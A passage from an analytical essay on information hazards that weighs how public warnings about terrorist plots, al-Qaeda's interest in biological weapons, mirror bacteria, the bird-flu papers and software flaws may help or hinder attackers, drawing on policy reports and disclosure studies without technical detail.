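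He also explains that officials keep choosing the narrower defences because they know people will judge them in hindsight. If terrorists attack a chemical plant, the public will ask why nobody protected chemical plants, and won't accept the excuse that nobody knew the target.

Schneier invited readers of his blog to invent terrorist plots, and 782 people responded by the deadline, according to The Irish Times' *US guru highlights pointlessness of security policy*. He argued that terrorism is rare because recruiting people, coordinating them and carrying out a plan are harder than most people think. If he is right, ideas for elaborate attacks are plentiful and one more makes little difference. His argument doesn't apply to *The Doomsday Flight*, because a hoax caller needs no recruits and hardly any plan.

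The Moussaoui arrest exposed a weakness in his preference for intelligence over scenarios. Investigators had found a suspicious man at a flight school, and the news reached the top of the CIA, but nobody there had in mind a scenario that made it alarming. Investigators can stop people without knowing their plans, but they must first recognise whom to stop, and that sometimes requires a fairly specific idea of what an attack would involve.

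A specific plot can also reveal a general weakness. Stronger cockpit doors, for example, would keep out hijackers whatever their aim. *Emerging Threats and Security Planning* (Jackson and Frelinger, 2009) uses this idea to sort hypothetical threats. It recommends that planners first ask whether a new scenario is a "niche threat" that existing security can deal with. Scenarios that are unusual enough to need separate attention, or that suggest significant new vulnerabilities, should then be ranked by how easily attackers could carry them out.

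Suicide hijacking would have passed the first of these tests. It looked like ordinary hijacking, but airlines had trained their crews to deal with hijackers who had demands, and that training did not suit hijackers who meant to crash the plane. The second test might have given the wrong result. Ranking by ease places attacks that many people could attempt above those that only a few determined people could, so a plot that needed several trained pilots who were willing to die would probably have ranked below a truck bomb.

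Knowing about this scenario was itself a defence. RUSI's *Airborne terrorism* describes how the passengers on United Airlines Flight 93, the last of the four planes hijacked on 11 September, realised they were going to die anyway and fought back. It argues that hostage-taking is a weaker tactic now that passengers expect the worst. An earlier public warning might have prepared people on the other planes to resist, but it might also have led passengers to attack hijackers who only wanted to divert the plane to Cuba.

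### What red teams have to show

Red teams became a regular source of hypothetical attacks after 2001, but no one seems to have published a measurement of how many attacks they have helped prevent. This is hard to measure, partly because attackers deterred by a new defence rarely tell anyone, and agencies have good reason to keep their red teams' findings secret. Jackson and Frelinger count red-team brainstorming among the sources that give planners too many scenarios, and they worry that responding to every one would scatter planners' efforts.

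It would be easier to measure how many of the weaknesses a red team finds are fixed, and how quickly. Clarke's 1998 exercise did badly on this measure, since it left the gap it found unresolved. An agency could also keep a dated list of its red team's scenarios, with the priority it gave each, and compare the list with later attacks.

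## Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons: warnings that attackers read

In April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote that al-Qaeda had overlooked chemical and biological weapons until its enemies repeatedly talked about them. His message is the clearest written evidence that public worry about a danger can give attackers an idea, but it is much weaker evidence that they would never have had the idea otherwise.

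### The computer from Kabul

According to ArtsJournal (2004), Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter in Kabul, paid $1,100 in November 2001 for a desktop and a laptop stolen from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the Taliban lost the city. The desktop, which Zawahiri had used most, held nearly a thousand text documents going back to 1997.

Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* reports that American officials confirmed the files were authentic, which matters because they were bought from a looter. At least one file also matched a known event. *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details of four years* (Cullison and Higgins, 2001) describes a letter asking the anti-Taliban commander Ahmed Shah Massoud to give an interview to a journalist named Karim Touzani. On 9 September 2001, two men posing as journalists, one with a passport in that name, fatally wounded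 Massoud with a hidden bomb.

On 15 April 1999, Zawahiri wrote to Mohammed Atef, al-Qaeda's military commander. He had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons, and he told Atef that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He wrote that the enemy had done this by repeatedly saying how simple it was to make such weapons from easily available materials.

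This is a nearly pure case of an attention hazard. Zawahiri was a doctor, so he presumably already knew that germs could kill people, and he could read the history of biological weapons in published books. He learned from the warnings that his enemy feared these weapons and thought they were easy to make.

### Whose warnings he may have meant

Zawahiri didn't say which warnings he had in mind. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, thinks he meant a November 1997 television appearance by William Cohen, the American Secretary of Defense. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of a biological agent, spread over Washington, would kill half the people there. Leitenberg considers this claim greatly exaggerated.

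His evidence for the link to Cohen is a personal communication, which nobody else can check. A photograph of Cohen with the bag reportedly turned up in Afghanistan, but that would show only that someone there had noticed him. A single broadcast also fits poorly with Zawahiri's remark that the enemy had raised the subject repeatedly.

He had many other statements to choose from. In 1997 a Pentagon advisory board wrote that chemical and biological weapons were relatively easy to obtain and that a few kilograms of a biological agent could threaten a whole city. Richard Danzig, who became Secretary of the Navy, published papers in 1997 and 1999 that called biological weapons cheap and the technology readily available. He wrote that one kilogram of a certain agent could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Leitenberg puts the amount at about 50 kilograms and the likely deaths at between zero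 and 95,000. He also recalls the slogan of those years, that a biological attack was a matter of when, not whether.

The claim that these weapons were easy to make caught Zawahiri's attention, and it is the one Leitenberg disputes most strongly. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, but a misleading part of the warning seems to have prompted much of Zawahiri's interest.

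### What the programme achieved

Al-Qaeda started a chemical and biological weapons programme in May 1999, a month after the message, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. According to Leitenberg, Zawahiri dismissed the early work after several months as "wasted effort and money". Leitenberg thinks this work was aimed at a chemical weapon. The group recruited a microbiologist for the biological work but dropped him in 2000 after he achieved little. His successor apparently had no working laboratory when American forces overran the group's bases in late 2001.

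People disagree about how close the group came to having a biological weapon. Leitenberg concludes that it never obtained a usable pathogen. But in March 2005 an American presidential commission on intelligence called the programme extensive and well organised, and reported signs that the group had acquired several agents, possibly as early as 1999. The commission also said that questions remained about the reliability of its information. Leitenberg adds that intelligence agencies had known almost nothing about the programme before the invasion, so whatever they found was bound to look more advanced than they had expected. His reading seems better supported, though he had not seen the classified reports that the commission relied on.

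On either account, al-Qaeda had an idea but not the ability to carry it out. Zawahiri partly recognised this, since he told Atef in the same message that they needed a specialist. Leitenberg lists five technical requirements for producing and using a biological weapon, and says the group failed to meet the first.

Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, explains the absence of an attack differently. She argues that al-Qaeda had the ambition and even the technical capability, but that the United States and its allies stopped it by destroying laboratories and capturing or killing the people who worked on weapons. She quotes Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, who gives most of the credit to the CIA and other American intelligence agencies.

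That may explain much of what happened after 2001, but not the two and a half years before, when the group had a safe haven in Afghanistan and still produced no weapon. However, that is a short time for this kind of work. Leitenberg notes that Iraq's government failed to produce a chemical weapon between 1971 and 1978, and that its biological programme also failed more than once in that decade. Iraq later succeeded at both. Al-Qaeda might also have succeeded if it had kept its bases, although it had nothing like a state's resources.

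The idea also outlasted the first attempt. Harmouch describes al-Qaeda books published in 2022 and 2023 that still urge the group to acquire such weapons, and she argues that cheaper biotechnology and AI have made the weapons easier to develop. If she is right, a warning that did little damage in 1999 could do more later.

### Would the group have thought of it anyway?

Leitenberg makes the strongest claim for the warnings' influence, writing that persistent exaggeration is "almost certainly the single greatest factor" in terrorist groups' interest in biological weapons. He also writes that American officials' statements in 1996 and 1997 provoked al-Qaeda's leaders. Lewis and colleagues, citing a 2002 magazine article, also state that American concern prompted the group's programme.

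Zawahiri's message is good evidence for this view because he was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to flatter or mislead the Americans. But he was also trying to persuade Atef to take the weapons seriously, and the enemy's fear of them helped his case, so he may have exaggerated how little the group had known.

Al-Qaeda had been looking for unconventional weapons for years by then. Harmouch reports that in the 1990s it paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan, at least 375 times the first budget for the chemical and biological programme. In 1998 Bin Laden declared that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was an Islamic duty. In *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat*, Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer who led the agency's work on the subject, suggests that the group wanted a biological weapon partly in case it couldn't get a nuclear one. A group already looking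 for alternatives to a nuclear bomb would probably have considered disease before long.

Al-Qaeda also had an example to follow. The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo, which had trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, spent four years trying to make biological weapons and failed. In March 1995 it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people. George Tenet, who ran the CIA from 1997 to 2004, traced al-Qaeda's interest in unconventional weapons to that attack. Aum began its biological work in 1990, well before Cohen's broadcast, so at least one group sought biological weapons without being prompted by that publicity.

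Tenet's account and Zawahiri's may both be partly right. The Tokyo attack was one of the main reasons American officials began to worry about biological terrorism, so the publicity that reached Zawahiri was partly a reaction to Aum. Even without the officials' warnings, he could have learned about Aum from ordinary news reports. The effect of the warnings is therefore very hard to separate from the effect of the attack.

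The chance of independent discovery (*r*) was probably high over five or ten years, so Leitenberg's claim is too strong. The warnings more likely led the programme to start earlier and made it seem cheap and easy. Even a short delay could have mattered, because a group that started three years later would have had no Afghan bases for a laboratory.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that al-Qaeda had a 70 per cent chance of taking up biological weapons within five years without prompting, and that such a programme had a 1 per cent chance of success. If warnings made the group certain to try and defences stayed the same, the chance of a successful attack would rise from 0.7 to 1 per cent. The warnings would reduce the overall risk only if they also led to defences that cut the programme's chance of success by more than 30 per cent, to below 0.7 per cent.

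There is little sign that defences before 2001 were that good, and some of the effort went into preparing for the wrong attack. Leitenberg quotes the director of the World Trade Center in 2001, who recalled that security experts told him the threat was chemical and biological. The director bought protective suits and training for his security staff.

Much more money followed that autumn, after someone posted bacterial spores to American journalists and politicians and killed five people. Within four years, the government had committed almost $30 billion to defence against biological terrorism. Al-Qaeda did not send the letters. The FBI eventually concluded that one of the government's own biological weapons researchers had sent them, someone who already had the skills and access that al-Qaeda lacked. If so, defensive programmes carry their own risk, because they give more people such expertise.

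### The norm of silence

Many people who work on preventing biological attacks avoid discussing new threats in public. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish describe this caution in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good with their time and money. Experienced members tell newcomers to stay away from the subject because speculation could inspire terrorists. They often can't explain further, since the explanation might be dangerous too.

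The three writers think this has gone too far, but they also give a good argument for caution. There are probably far more biosecurity researchers than would-be biological terrorists, and the researchers are often better educated and more creative. If researchers publish everything they think of, they could easily give attackers ideas the attackers would never have had. The same applies to people who are merely careless. In 1997 the New Zealand government refused to approve a rabbit disease for pest control, and the authorities believe that farmers then smuggled it in and released it.

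Biosecurity experts disagree about how much to say. *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes eleven of them. One worries that acknowledging that a kind of harm is possible can be the most dangerous disclosure, and compares the situation to the secrecy around the atomic bomb in the early 1940s. This expert tells only the people who need to know. Another asks whether sharing the information is necessary to get something done, and whether the listener has the power to act and can be discreet. A third is irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining how to misuse it, and wants them to consider "shutting the hell up".

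Others in the same interviews say that secrecy makes their work worse. One found it surprisingly hard to learn what problem the field was trying to solve. Another says that a few people have gained a lot of influence by holding secret information. This expert has found too many mistakes in those people's reasoning on other subjects to trust them that much. The expert suspects that their ideas about the main threats also contain serious errors, but can't find or correct them because nobody will share the analyses. Even so, this expert keeps the secrets, out of a wish to be cooperative and trustworthy. Bostrom and his coauthors recommend roughly this as a remedy for the unilateralist's curse, but the interview shows that it can leave errors uncorrected.

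Lewis and colleagues describe a case in which withholding information let a false alarm last longer. In 2013 scientists reported a new toxin that existing treatments could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. This also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment or check the claim. When others later received samples, they found that the toxin was less novel than reported and that an existing treatment worked.

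Secrecy can also leave defenders uninformed. Companies that make DNA to order have to judge whether a customer's request is dangerous. According to one of the experts interviewed, the government tells them about only some of the sequences it considers dangerous, because it worries about spreading the information. The expert calls this probably the best argument against secrecy. Keeping the other sequences from these companies seems hard to justify, because private sharing should reach companies like these.

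People who could cause an accident may miss a warning too. Crawford and colleagues give an example from the early 1970s, when a graduate student told other students about an experiment her laboratory was considering. Another scientist heard about it only because she had mentioned it, and he warned her supervisor, Paul Berg, of a danger the laboratory had not fully thought through.

Secrecy could also lead to duplicated work, since people can't build on projects they don't know about, but the evidence for this is thin. In the discussion below the essay, one of its authors asked whether the field had dozens of redundant projects because people struggled to find out what others had done. Gregory Lewis, the lead author of the biotechnology paper, replied that neither this nor the other bottlenecks she suggested quite described the problem. He often found that somebody was already working on an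 idea he had just had, but he took this as a sign that existing experts covered the field fairly well.

Lewis also doubted that fear of inspiring attackers was the usual reason for discretion. Biosecurity involves governments and other powerful groups, and a clumsy public remark can offend people whose support a project needs. If he is right, relaxing the rules on dangerous information would make the field only somewhat more open.

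### Warning people without advertising the weapon

One expert who favours openness told 80,000 Hours that mentioning a theoretical possibility gives no new idea to anyone who knows the subject, and that people without that knowledge will struggle to use it. Al-Qaeda's record supports the second claim better than the first. By his own account, Zawahiri took an idea from public warnings, but the group then failed to make it work. The same expert argues that governments rarely fix a weakness unless someone publicises it. Scientists concerned about mirror bacteria also chose to publish their warnings.

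Another expert thinks exaggerated stories do the most harm. A claim that someone could build a devastating weapon in a garage in two months sounds exciting to a person who wants to cause harm. An honest account would describe slow, expensive work that would probably fail and might well lead to arrest. This fits Zawahiri's message closely, since he was responding to claims that the weapons were simple to make. Officials could have left out those claims without withholding anything useful from defenders.

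A warning that stresses the difficulties has to stay general, because a detailed explanation would show attackers which problems to solve. It may also raise less money. Leitenberg reports that some people admit to exaggerating the threat and defend this by saying that politicians won't otherwise pay for prevention. Researchers can do little about this by keeping quiet, because many of the loudest warnings in the late 1990s came from senior officials.

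## Mirror bacteria: publishing a danger before anyone can build it

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria, which nobody knew how to make. Unlike al-Qaeda, which had wanted a biological weapon but lacked the skill to produce one, the people most likely to make mirror bacteria were skilled researchers who meant no harm, and several of them signed the warning. The signatories knew the warning might also interest someone who did mean harm, and a longer report released with it explains why they published it anyway.

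### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Chemists call this handedness chirality. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Such a bacterium could not evolve from ordinary life because the half-reversed stages in between would not work properly, so someone would have to make it.

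By itself, such a bacterium would behave like an ordinary one. It might be dangerous because living things recognise one another largely by the shapes of their molecules. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that studies the risk, compared immune receptors to gloves in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. A left hand fits badly into a right-handed glove, so the body might fail to detect the bacterium, and many of its later defences depend on that initial detection.

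*Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), warns that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The viruses that kill vast numbers of ordinary bacteria would not stop them. The Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, one of the signatories, is "absolutely 100 percent sure" of this, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). Many microscopic creatures that eat bacteria might also leave mirror bacteria alone. Mirror bacteria would have trouble finding food of the right handedness, but some nutrients have no handedness.

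Adamala and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out mirror bacteria invading many ecosystems and causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. The scenario is speculative because they did not predict that this would happen. Most of the signatories were sceptical at first.

### From a funding idea to a warning

For years, the same mismatch with ordinary life made mirror organisms seem safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that mirror life could be sealed off and not affect other organisms. Scientists had warned against making it as early as 1992, according to BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026), but Smith says they mostly mentioned the risks in passing.

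In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days in Northern Virginia thinking of daring projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. They settled on mirror bacteria as a compelling candidate, according to Stephen Ornes's *MIT Technology Review* article *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Smith reports that John Glass, a synthetic biologist who took part, said everyone thought it sounded like a cool idea. Smith adds that there were no immunologists or ecologists in the room. That year a team won grants of about $4 million to work towards mirror life, Zadeh reports in *The Doomsday Organism*. One member of the team, Kate Adamala, became the first author of the warning.

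Also in 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began funding the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biological dangers, including mirror bacteria. Esvelt grew more worried as he read. According to Ornes, Esvelt explained his concerns to the microbiologist David Relman at a restaurant outside Washington in February 2022, hoping to hear that he had missed something, but Relman was troubled by what he heard.

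By mid-2024 Szostak and Glass were leading a working group that asked specialists to look for flaws in the argument. Shortly before publication, Glass briefed a security committee of synthetic biologists, who had to keep the news confidential for a few weeks. The article and a 299-page technical report came out on 12 December.

The private review gave experts time to look for mistakes before anyone alarmed the public, but the researchers doing the work learned of the danger late. Zadeh writes that Adamala's team learned of it only around 2024, about five years after Open Philanthropy began funding research into it. The delay probably did little harm because nobody was close to making a mirror cell, but it could have done a great deal with a faster-moving technology.

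In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a former mirror-cell researcher at the University of Minnesota explains why the people trying to build mirror cells missed the danger. Each worked on one part of the project, and none had the training to think about ecology or medicine. The researcher calls it lucky that others caught the problem in time.

### Why they published

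The *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* includes a short "Rationale for Public Release". Its authors accept that their report will draw attention to something destructive, and they don't think publicity is always the best response to a threat. Their argument for it here runs roughly as follows:

1. Without a warning, well-meaning scientists would probably create mirror bacteria eventually. Many had wanted to for years, and several public funders had supported them.
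2. Those scientists can't take precautions, or decide to stop, if they don't know about the danger. An accident could do irreversible harm even if nobody intended any.
3. Success within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, with many skilled people, a large budget and free access to specialised suppliers. A reckless or malicious group would struggle to manage this alone.
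4. A warning therefore deprives such a group of the help it needs most, which is the work of legitimate laboratories, and tells it very little that it can use soon.
5. These obstacles will shrink as biology advances, so the discussion has to start while they are still large. They could stay large if scientists agree not to make certain key components and suppliers keep watch on certain materials.

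There is good evidence for the first step. Zimmer (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that several teams had already begun working towards mirror cells. The third depends on cost. The Human Genome Project took about 13 years and nearly $3.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*. Smith cites lower estimates of $500 million to $1 billion. Even the lowest is more than 100,000 times al-Qaeda's first budget for chemical and biological weapons. A government or a very large company could still afford it, so the argument is much more reassuring about terrorists than about states.

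The fifth step creates an attention hazard, because a public list of components that nobody should make also shows an attacker which ones matter. The list is of little use to someone who can't make any of the components, but it will become more useful as the techniques for making them get easier.

### How well-meaning builders change the balance

For most dangers, the protective effect (*d*) comes from things defenders build, such as a software repair or a stronger cockpit door. Adamala and colleagues doubt that drugs or resistant crops could be enough against mirror bacteria, because nobody could protect every wild plant and animal. Nearly all of *d* would have to come from scientists not making certain things.

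Independent discovery (*r*) also works unusually in this case. If nobody had spoken up, research would have continued, and the danger would have become easier to notice as a mirror cell came closer to being built. Attackers who noticed it then would also have found most of the tools they needed already developed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a warning well-meaning builders have a 5 per cent chance of accidentally causing a catastrophe over 30 years. Attackers who know of the idea have a 2 per cent chance of succeeding with the tools those builders develop, and *r* is 0.5. The table shows the sum of the two risks, which is close to the combined risk when both are small. The warning cuts each risk by 80 per cent in the second row and by only 10 per cent in the third.

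| | Accident | Attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Publication, and most scientists heed it | 1% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Publication, and few scientists heed it | 4.5% | 1.8% | 6.3% |

If attack were the only risk, publication would have to cut that risk by more than half to be worthwhile. If accidents are also counted, cutting both risks by more than a seventh is enough. A warning that persuades hardly anyone still does net harm, because attackers learn of the danger while the tools remain available.

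The scientists who gave up the goal of building mirror bacteria and signed the warning had changed their minds during private discussions, so their example supports telling builders privately rather than publishing. But a private briefing can't reach every laboratory, funder and future student who might take up the idea, and telling every synthetic biologist would effectively make the danger public. As with the unilateralist's curse, one unconvinced team could be enough to build the bacteria.

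### What followed

The public took little notice. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist who had heard Glass's confidential briefing, told Zadeh that she had expected an outcry and was shocked when none came. That may have been fine for this warning, since it most needed to reach scientists and funders.

Scientists and international bodies responded to the published warning. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent the creation of mirror life. Scientists debated the subject at conferences in Paris and Manchester that year, and more than 125 people attended an American workshop described in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and in March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called for clear red lines. Researchers have also done some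 defensive work, including proposing an optical test that could detect mirror organisms.

The signatories do not believe that any researchers are actively trying to create mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. BBC Science Focus also reported in July 2026 that no research group was known to be doing so. Smith says that everyone who had publicly wanted to make mirror life now opposes it.

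Outsiders can check this only in part, because they rely on the grants and papers that openly funded projects leave behind, and a secret programme might leave neither. A RAND strategy report published in July 2026 also says that some laboratories have said they aim to build a viable mirror cell, although those statements may predate the warning.

Smith's broader claim looks too strong. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting of cell-synthesis researchers in Tokyo in September 2025. In a video message, the biochemist Yoshihiro Shimizu said that he considered mirror life a goal of synthetic-cell research, and that it would be better to proceed if containment could guarantee safety. Most attendees saw no problem with creating mirror entities that people could control, such as fragile artificial cells. Adamala and colleagues would forbid even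 mirror organisms with built-in safeguards, because someone could later remove the safeguards. Fujiwara and colleagues acknowledge that the audience may not have been typical, but it included people with relevant skills, many of whom remained unconvinced.

It is also hard to say what counts as pursuing the goal. Zadeh reports that Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has been trying for ten years to make a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine that makes proteins in cells. A mirror ribosome could help produce new drugs, and it poses no such danger by itself because it can't reproduce. Glass thinks making one would bring a mirror cell much closer, while Smith says nobody knows how much closer. Some scientists regard it as a red line, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Zhu has warned against hasty bans.

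Sebastian Oehm, another signatory, told BBC Science Focus that the line should fall well short of the final bad outcome, so that crossing it slightly doesn't put the world at risk. Smith's example is human embryo editing. Scientists had broadly agreed not to use it to make babies, but the technique already existed, and in 2018 He Jiankui announced that he had done it.

### Doubts about the danger

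Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas, says in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" outside a laboratory. He compares them to people arriving in a world where every molecule was reversed, who would struggle to find food they could use and face fierce competition from the natives.

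Chikara Furusawa, who studies how microbes evolve, made a related point at a second Japanese meeting. Ordinary bacteria can make evolutionary leaps by picking up genes from one another, but mirror bacteria could not take genes from natural life, so they would adapt slowly. He considered the global threat relatively low. Adamala and colleagues agree that limited food would be a handicap, but think that freedom from predators might outweigh it. Nobody has measured whether it would. Ellington and Furusawa are more persuasive about the accidental escape of a feeble organism than about someone deliberately making a hardy one.

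The immune argument is open to question too. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short mirror-image protein fragments have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, agree that the immune system would not be completely defenceless. They still oppose making mirror organisms because they think the risks far outweigh the benefits and are unsure whether anyone could keep those risks small.

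Others doubt that anyone can assess the risk. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop in Washington in September 2025, held at the request of Smith's organisation. One participant said that significant evidence needed to assess the threat was missing, and Michael Imperiale thought the risks and benefits were difficult, if not impossible, to quantify. Someone at the Tokyo meeting recalled a spoof campaign to ban water under the name "dihydrogen monoxide", to show that anything sounds dangerous if people hear only about its hazards.

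Making a mirror bacterium to see what it does would be like exploding a bomb to find out whether the air burns. A safer experiment is to expose an ordinary bacterium to mirror-image molecules, because by symmetry it should fare as a mirror bacterium would among ordinary ones. Researchers can also test mirror-image treatments on ordinary bacteria. Like the Oak Ridge measurements of nitrogen, these experiments would endanger nobody, even if the results were frightening. Smith doubts that a few of them could show that mirror bacteria are safe, because the term covers many possible organisms.

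He thinks the uncertainty favours stopping now, because scientists can resume paused work but can't undo a discovery. Some people at the Tokyo meeting questioned how easily work would resume, since rules on genetic modification had proved hard to remove. They also saw larger benefits than Adamala and colleagues do, including new drugs and materials. Ellington worries about what else an alarm raised 25 years early might prevent. If they are right, a pause would do more harm than Smith suggests, which is a good reason to keep the ban narrow. Adamala and colleagues recommended leaving most research on mirror molecules unrestricted.

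*How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes an expert who doesn't take the threat seriously at all, because nobody has come close to making mirror life. The signatories see this as the reason to act, because scientists still have time to choose a different course.

George Church signed the warning, yet he told Harvard Magazine, as Zadeh reports, that a sufficiently mischievous person could "start with what we've already published and run with it". Smith says Church thinks mirror life might be only a couple of years away. Most synthetic biologists who work on the subject say 10 to 30 years, and a leading scientist at the Tokyo meeting thought it might take more than 100.

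If Church is right, attackers could use the idea much sooner than the rationale assumed, so publicising it was riskier than expected. But the technical papers he seems to have had in mind were already public, and without a warning, well-meaning scientists would have kept adding to them. Starting work on a mirror cell is also a long way from completing one. Oehm compares a mirror cell to a dish that needs both ingredients and a recipe, and says that nobody has either.

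### Being open without starting a race

On 31 July 2026 RAND, an American research organisation, published two reports on how governments should respond. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that governments can't wait and see, because there are few reliable early warning signs and containment might become impossible once the first experiment succeeds. Since a mirror organism made anywhere could threaten everyone, they want the United States to work with both allies and rivals, especially China.

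They call secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing". The materials and skills are spread around the world, so no government could keep them to itself, and countries that can't see one another's research are more likely to misjudge it. If a government hid its work on mirror biology, a rival might suspect a weapon, much as Flyorov inferred an American bomb project from the missing papers, and start its own programme.

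Careless openness could have the same result. Kalra and colleagues urge great caution with any statement that could create mistrust or encourage competition. A minister who announced that a rival might be building mirror bacteria could persuade their own generals that the organism was worth having. Japan seems to have concluded that biological weapons were worth having when Western powers renounced them. Governments can avoid this by speaking freely about the danger and their own research while being careful with accusations.

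Kalra and colleagues also want the United States to commit clearly to never developing mirror life, even if it suspects others are developing it. This promise should be easier to keep than a promise to give up nuclear weapons. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out, nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage, whereas mirror bacteria seem to offer no substantial benefit. They might well infect the owner's people and crops. The promise would be harder to keep if leaders came to believe they could control the organism. Kalra and colleagues list this belief as one reason someone might build it.

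The second report, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), notes that governments had not yet set out policies on the subject or a way to explain it. It recommends that governments use accessible language, be transparent, choose analogies carefully, tailor messages to each audience, and prepare for objections and misunderstandings.

The advice about analogies seems especially important. Comparing mirror bacteria to the atomic bomb conveys the scale of the danger, but it also makes them sound like a source of power. Smith instead compares them to a world where people could catch Ebola from trees, which no general would want. That world might still appeal to someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible, and careful wording offers little protection against such a person, so the organism has to be kept very hard to make.

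### The bird-flu papers

Scientists faced a very different choice in 2011, when an American and a Dutch laboratory submitted papers on bird flu to journals. Few people had ever caught the virus, but about half of the known patients had died. The laboratories had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets. The US government learned of the experiments only when the laboratories submitted the papers.

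Its biosecurity advisory board, on which Imperiale served, first recommended tiered disclosure, in which the journals would tell everyone that the virus could become transmissible between mammals, but only people who needed the exact mutations would receive them. The researchers then revised their papers. After consulting the researchers, the journals and public health authorities, the board recommended publishing both papers, which appeared in 2012.

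Tiered disclosure was at least possible with bird flu, because the board could separate the general finding from the details. With mirror bacteria, nobody had a recipe to withhold, and the scientists who might build them needed to know the general finding. Imperiale and Casadevall find it reassuring that scientists are debating mirror life before anyone has done a dangerous experiment. With bird flu, two laboratories had already made the new viruses by the time the board could influence who read about them.

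## Software flaws: how often attackers find the same thing

Nobody knows how soon another laboratory would have made a similar bird-flu virus if the two papers had stayed secret. For most dangers, we can only guess at independent discovery (*r*), but people have tried to measure it in computer security. Many researchers search the same programs for flaws and report what they find to the makers, whose records show how often two people found the same flaw.

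A flaw here means a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its owner wouldn't allow. The maker repairs it with a patch, a change to the program that users must install. An unknown flaw, or zero-day, is one with no public patch, often because the maker doesn't know about it. Attackers value these flaws because they work even against people who install every patch promptly.

### Who hears about a flaw first

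In the 1990s, some researchers grew tired of reporting software flaws to companies and waiting indefinitely for a patch, so they set up public mailing lists and posted the flaws there. This practice, called full disclosure, pressured the companies, but attackers learned of each flaw before anyone could fix it.

Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the software's maker about the flaw first and sets a deadline for publication. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, describes the industry convention as publication 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The 45 days give users time to install the patch. The deadline gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly, which a private warning without a deadline does not.

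Criminals keep flaws secret so they can break into computers, and governments do the same for spying and police work. The United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws its agencies may withhold. Keeping a flaw secret leaves the country's own citizens exposed if somebody else finds it, so the decision depends heavily on *r*.

### Two attempts to count

In 2017 two teams published estimates within months of each other. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), used records from a private group that found unknown flaws and wrote exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. The records covered more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Other people found and made public 5.76 per cent of the group's stock of flaws in a typical year, 0.87 per cent in a typical 90 days, and about 40 per cent over the whole 14 years.

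*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used software makers' records instead. Of the 2,679 flaws it covered, nearly all of them serious, 12.7 per cent had reports from at least two independent finders. The rate was 3.5 per cent for OpenSSL (a library that encrypts web traffic), 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser, 14.0 per cent for the Firefox browser and 21.9 per cent for the Android phone system.

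These are the corrected figures. Herr and colleagues first reported rates as high as 19.6 per cent for 2016, then found that many of the duplicate reports for Chrome came from Google's own automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice.

The two teams studied different flaws. RAND's came from a group that wanted working exploits, and Ablon and Bogart think its stock resembled what a sophisticated government might hold. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had chosen to report in open-source programs. Most of the makers pay rewards for such reports, which draws many people to the same code. Flaws that are easier to find also get more duplicate reports. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9 per cent of its most severe flaws had more than one finder, compared with 28.1 per cent in the next category down.

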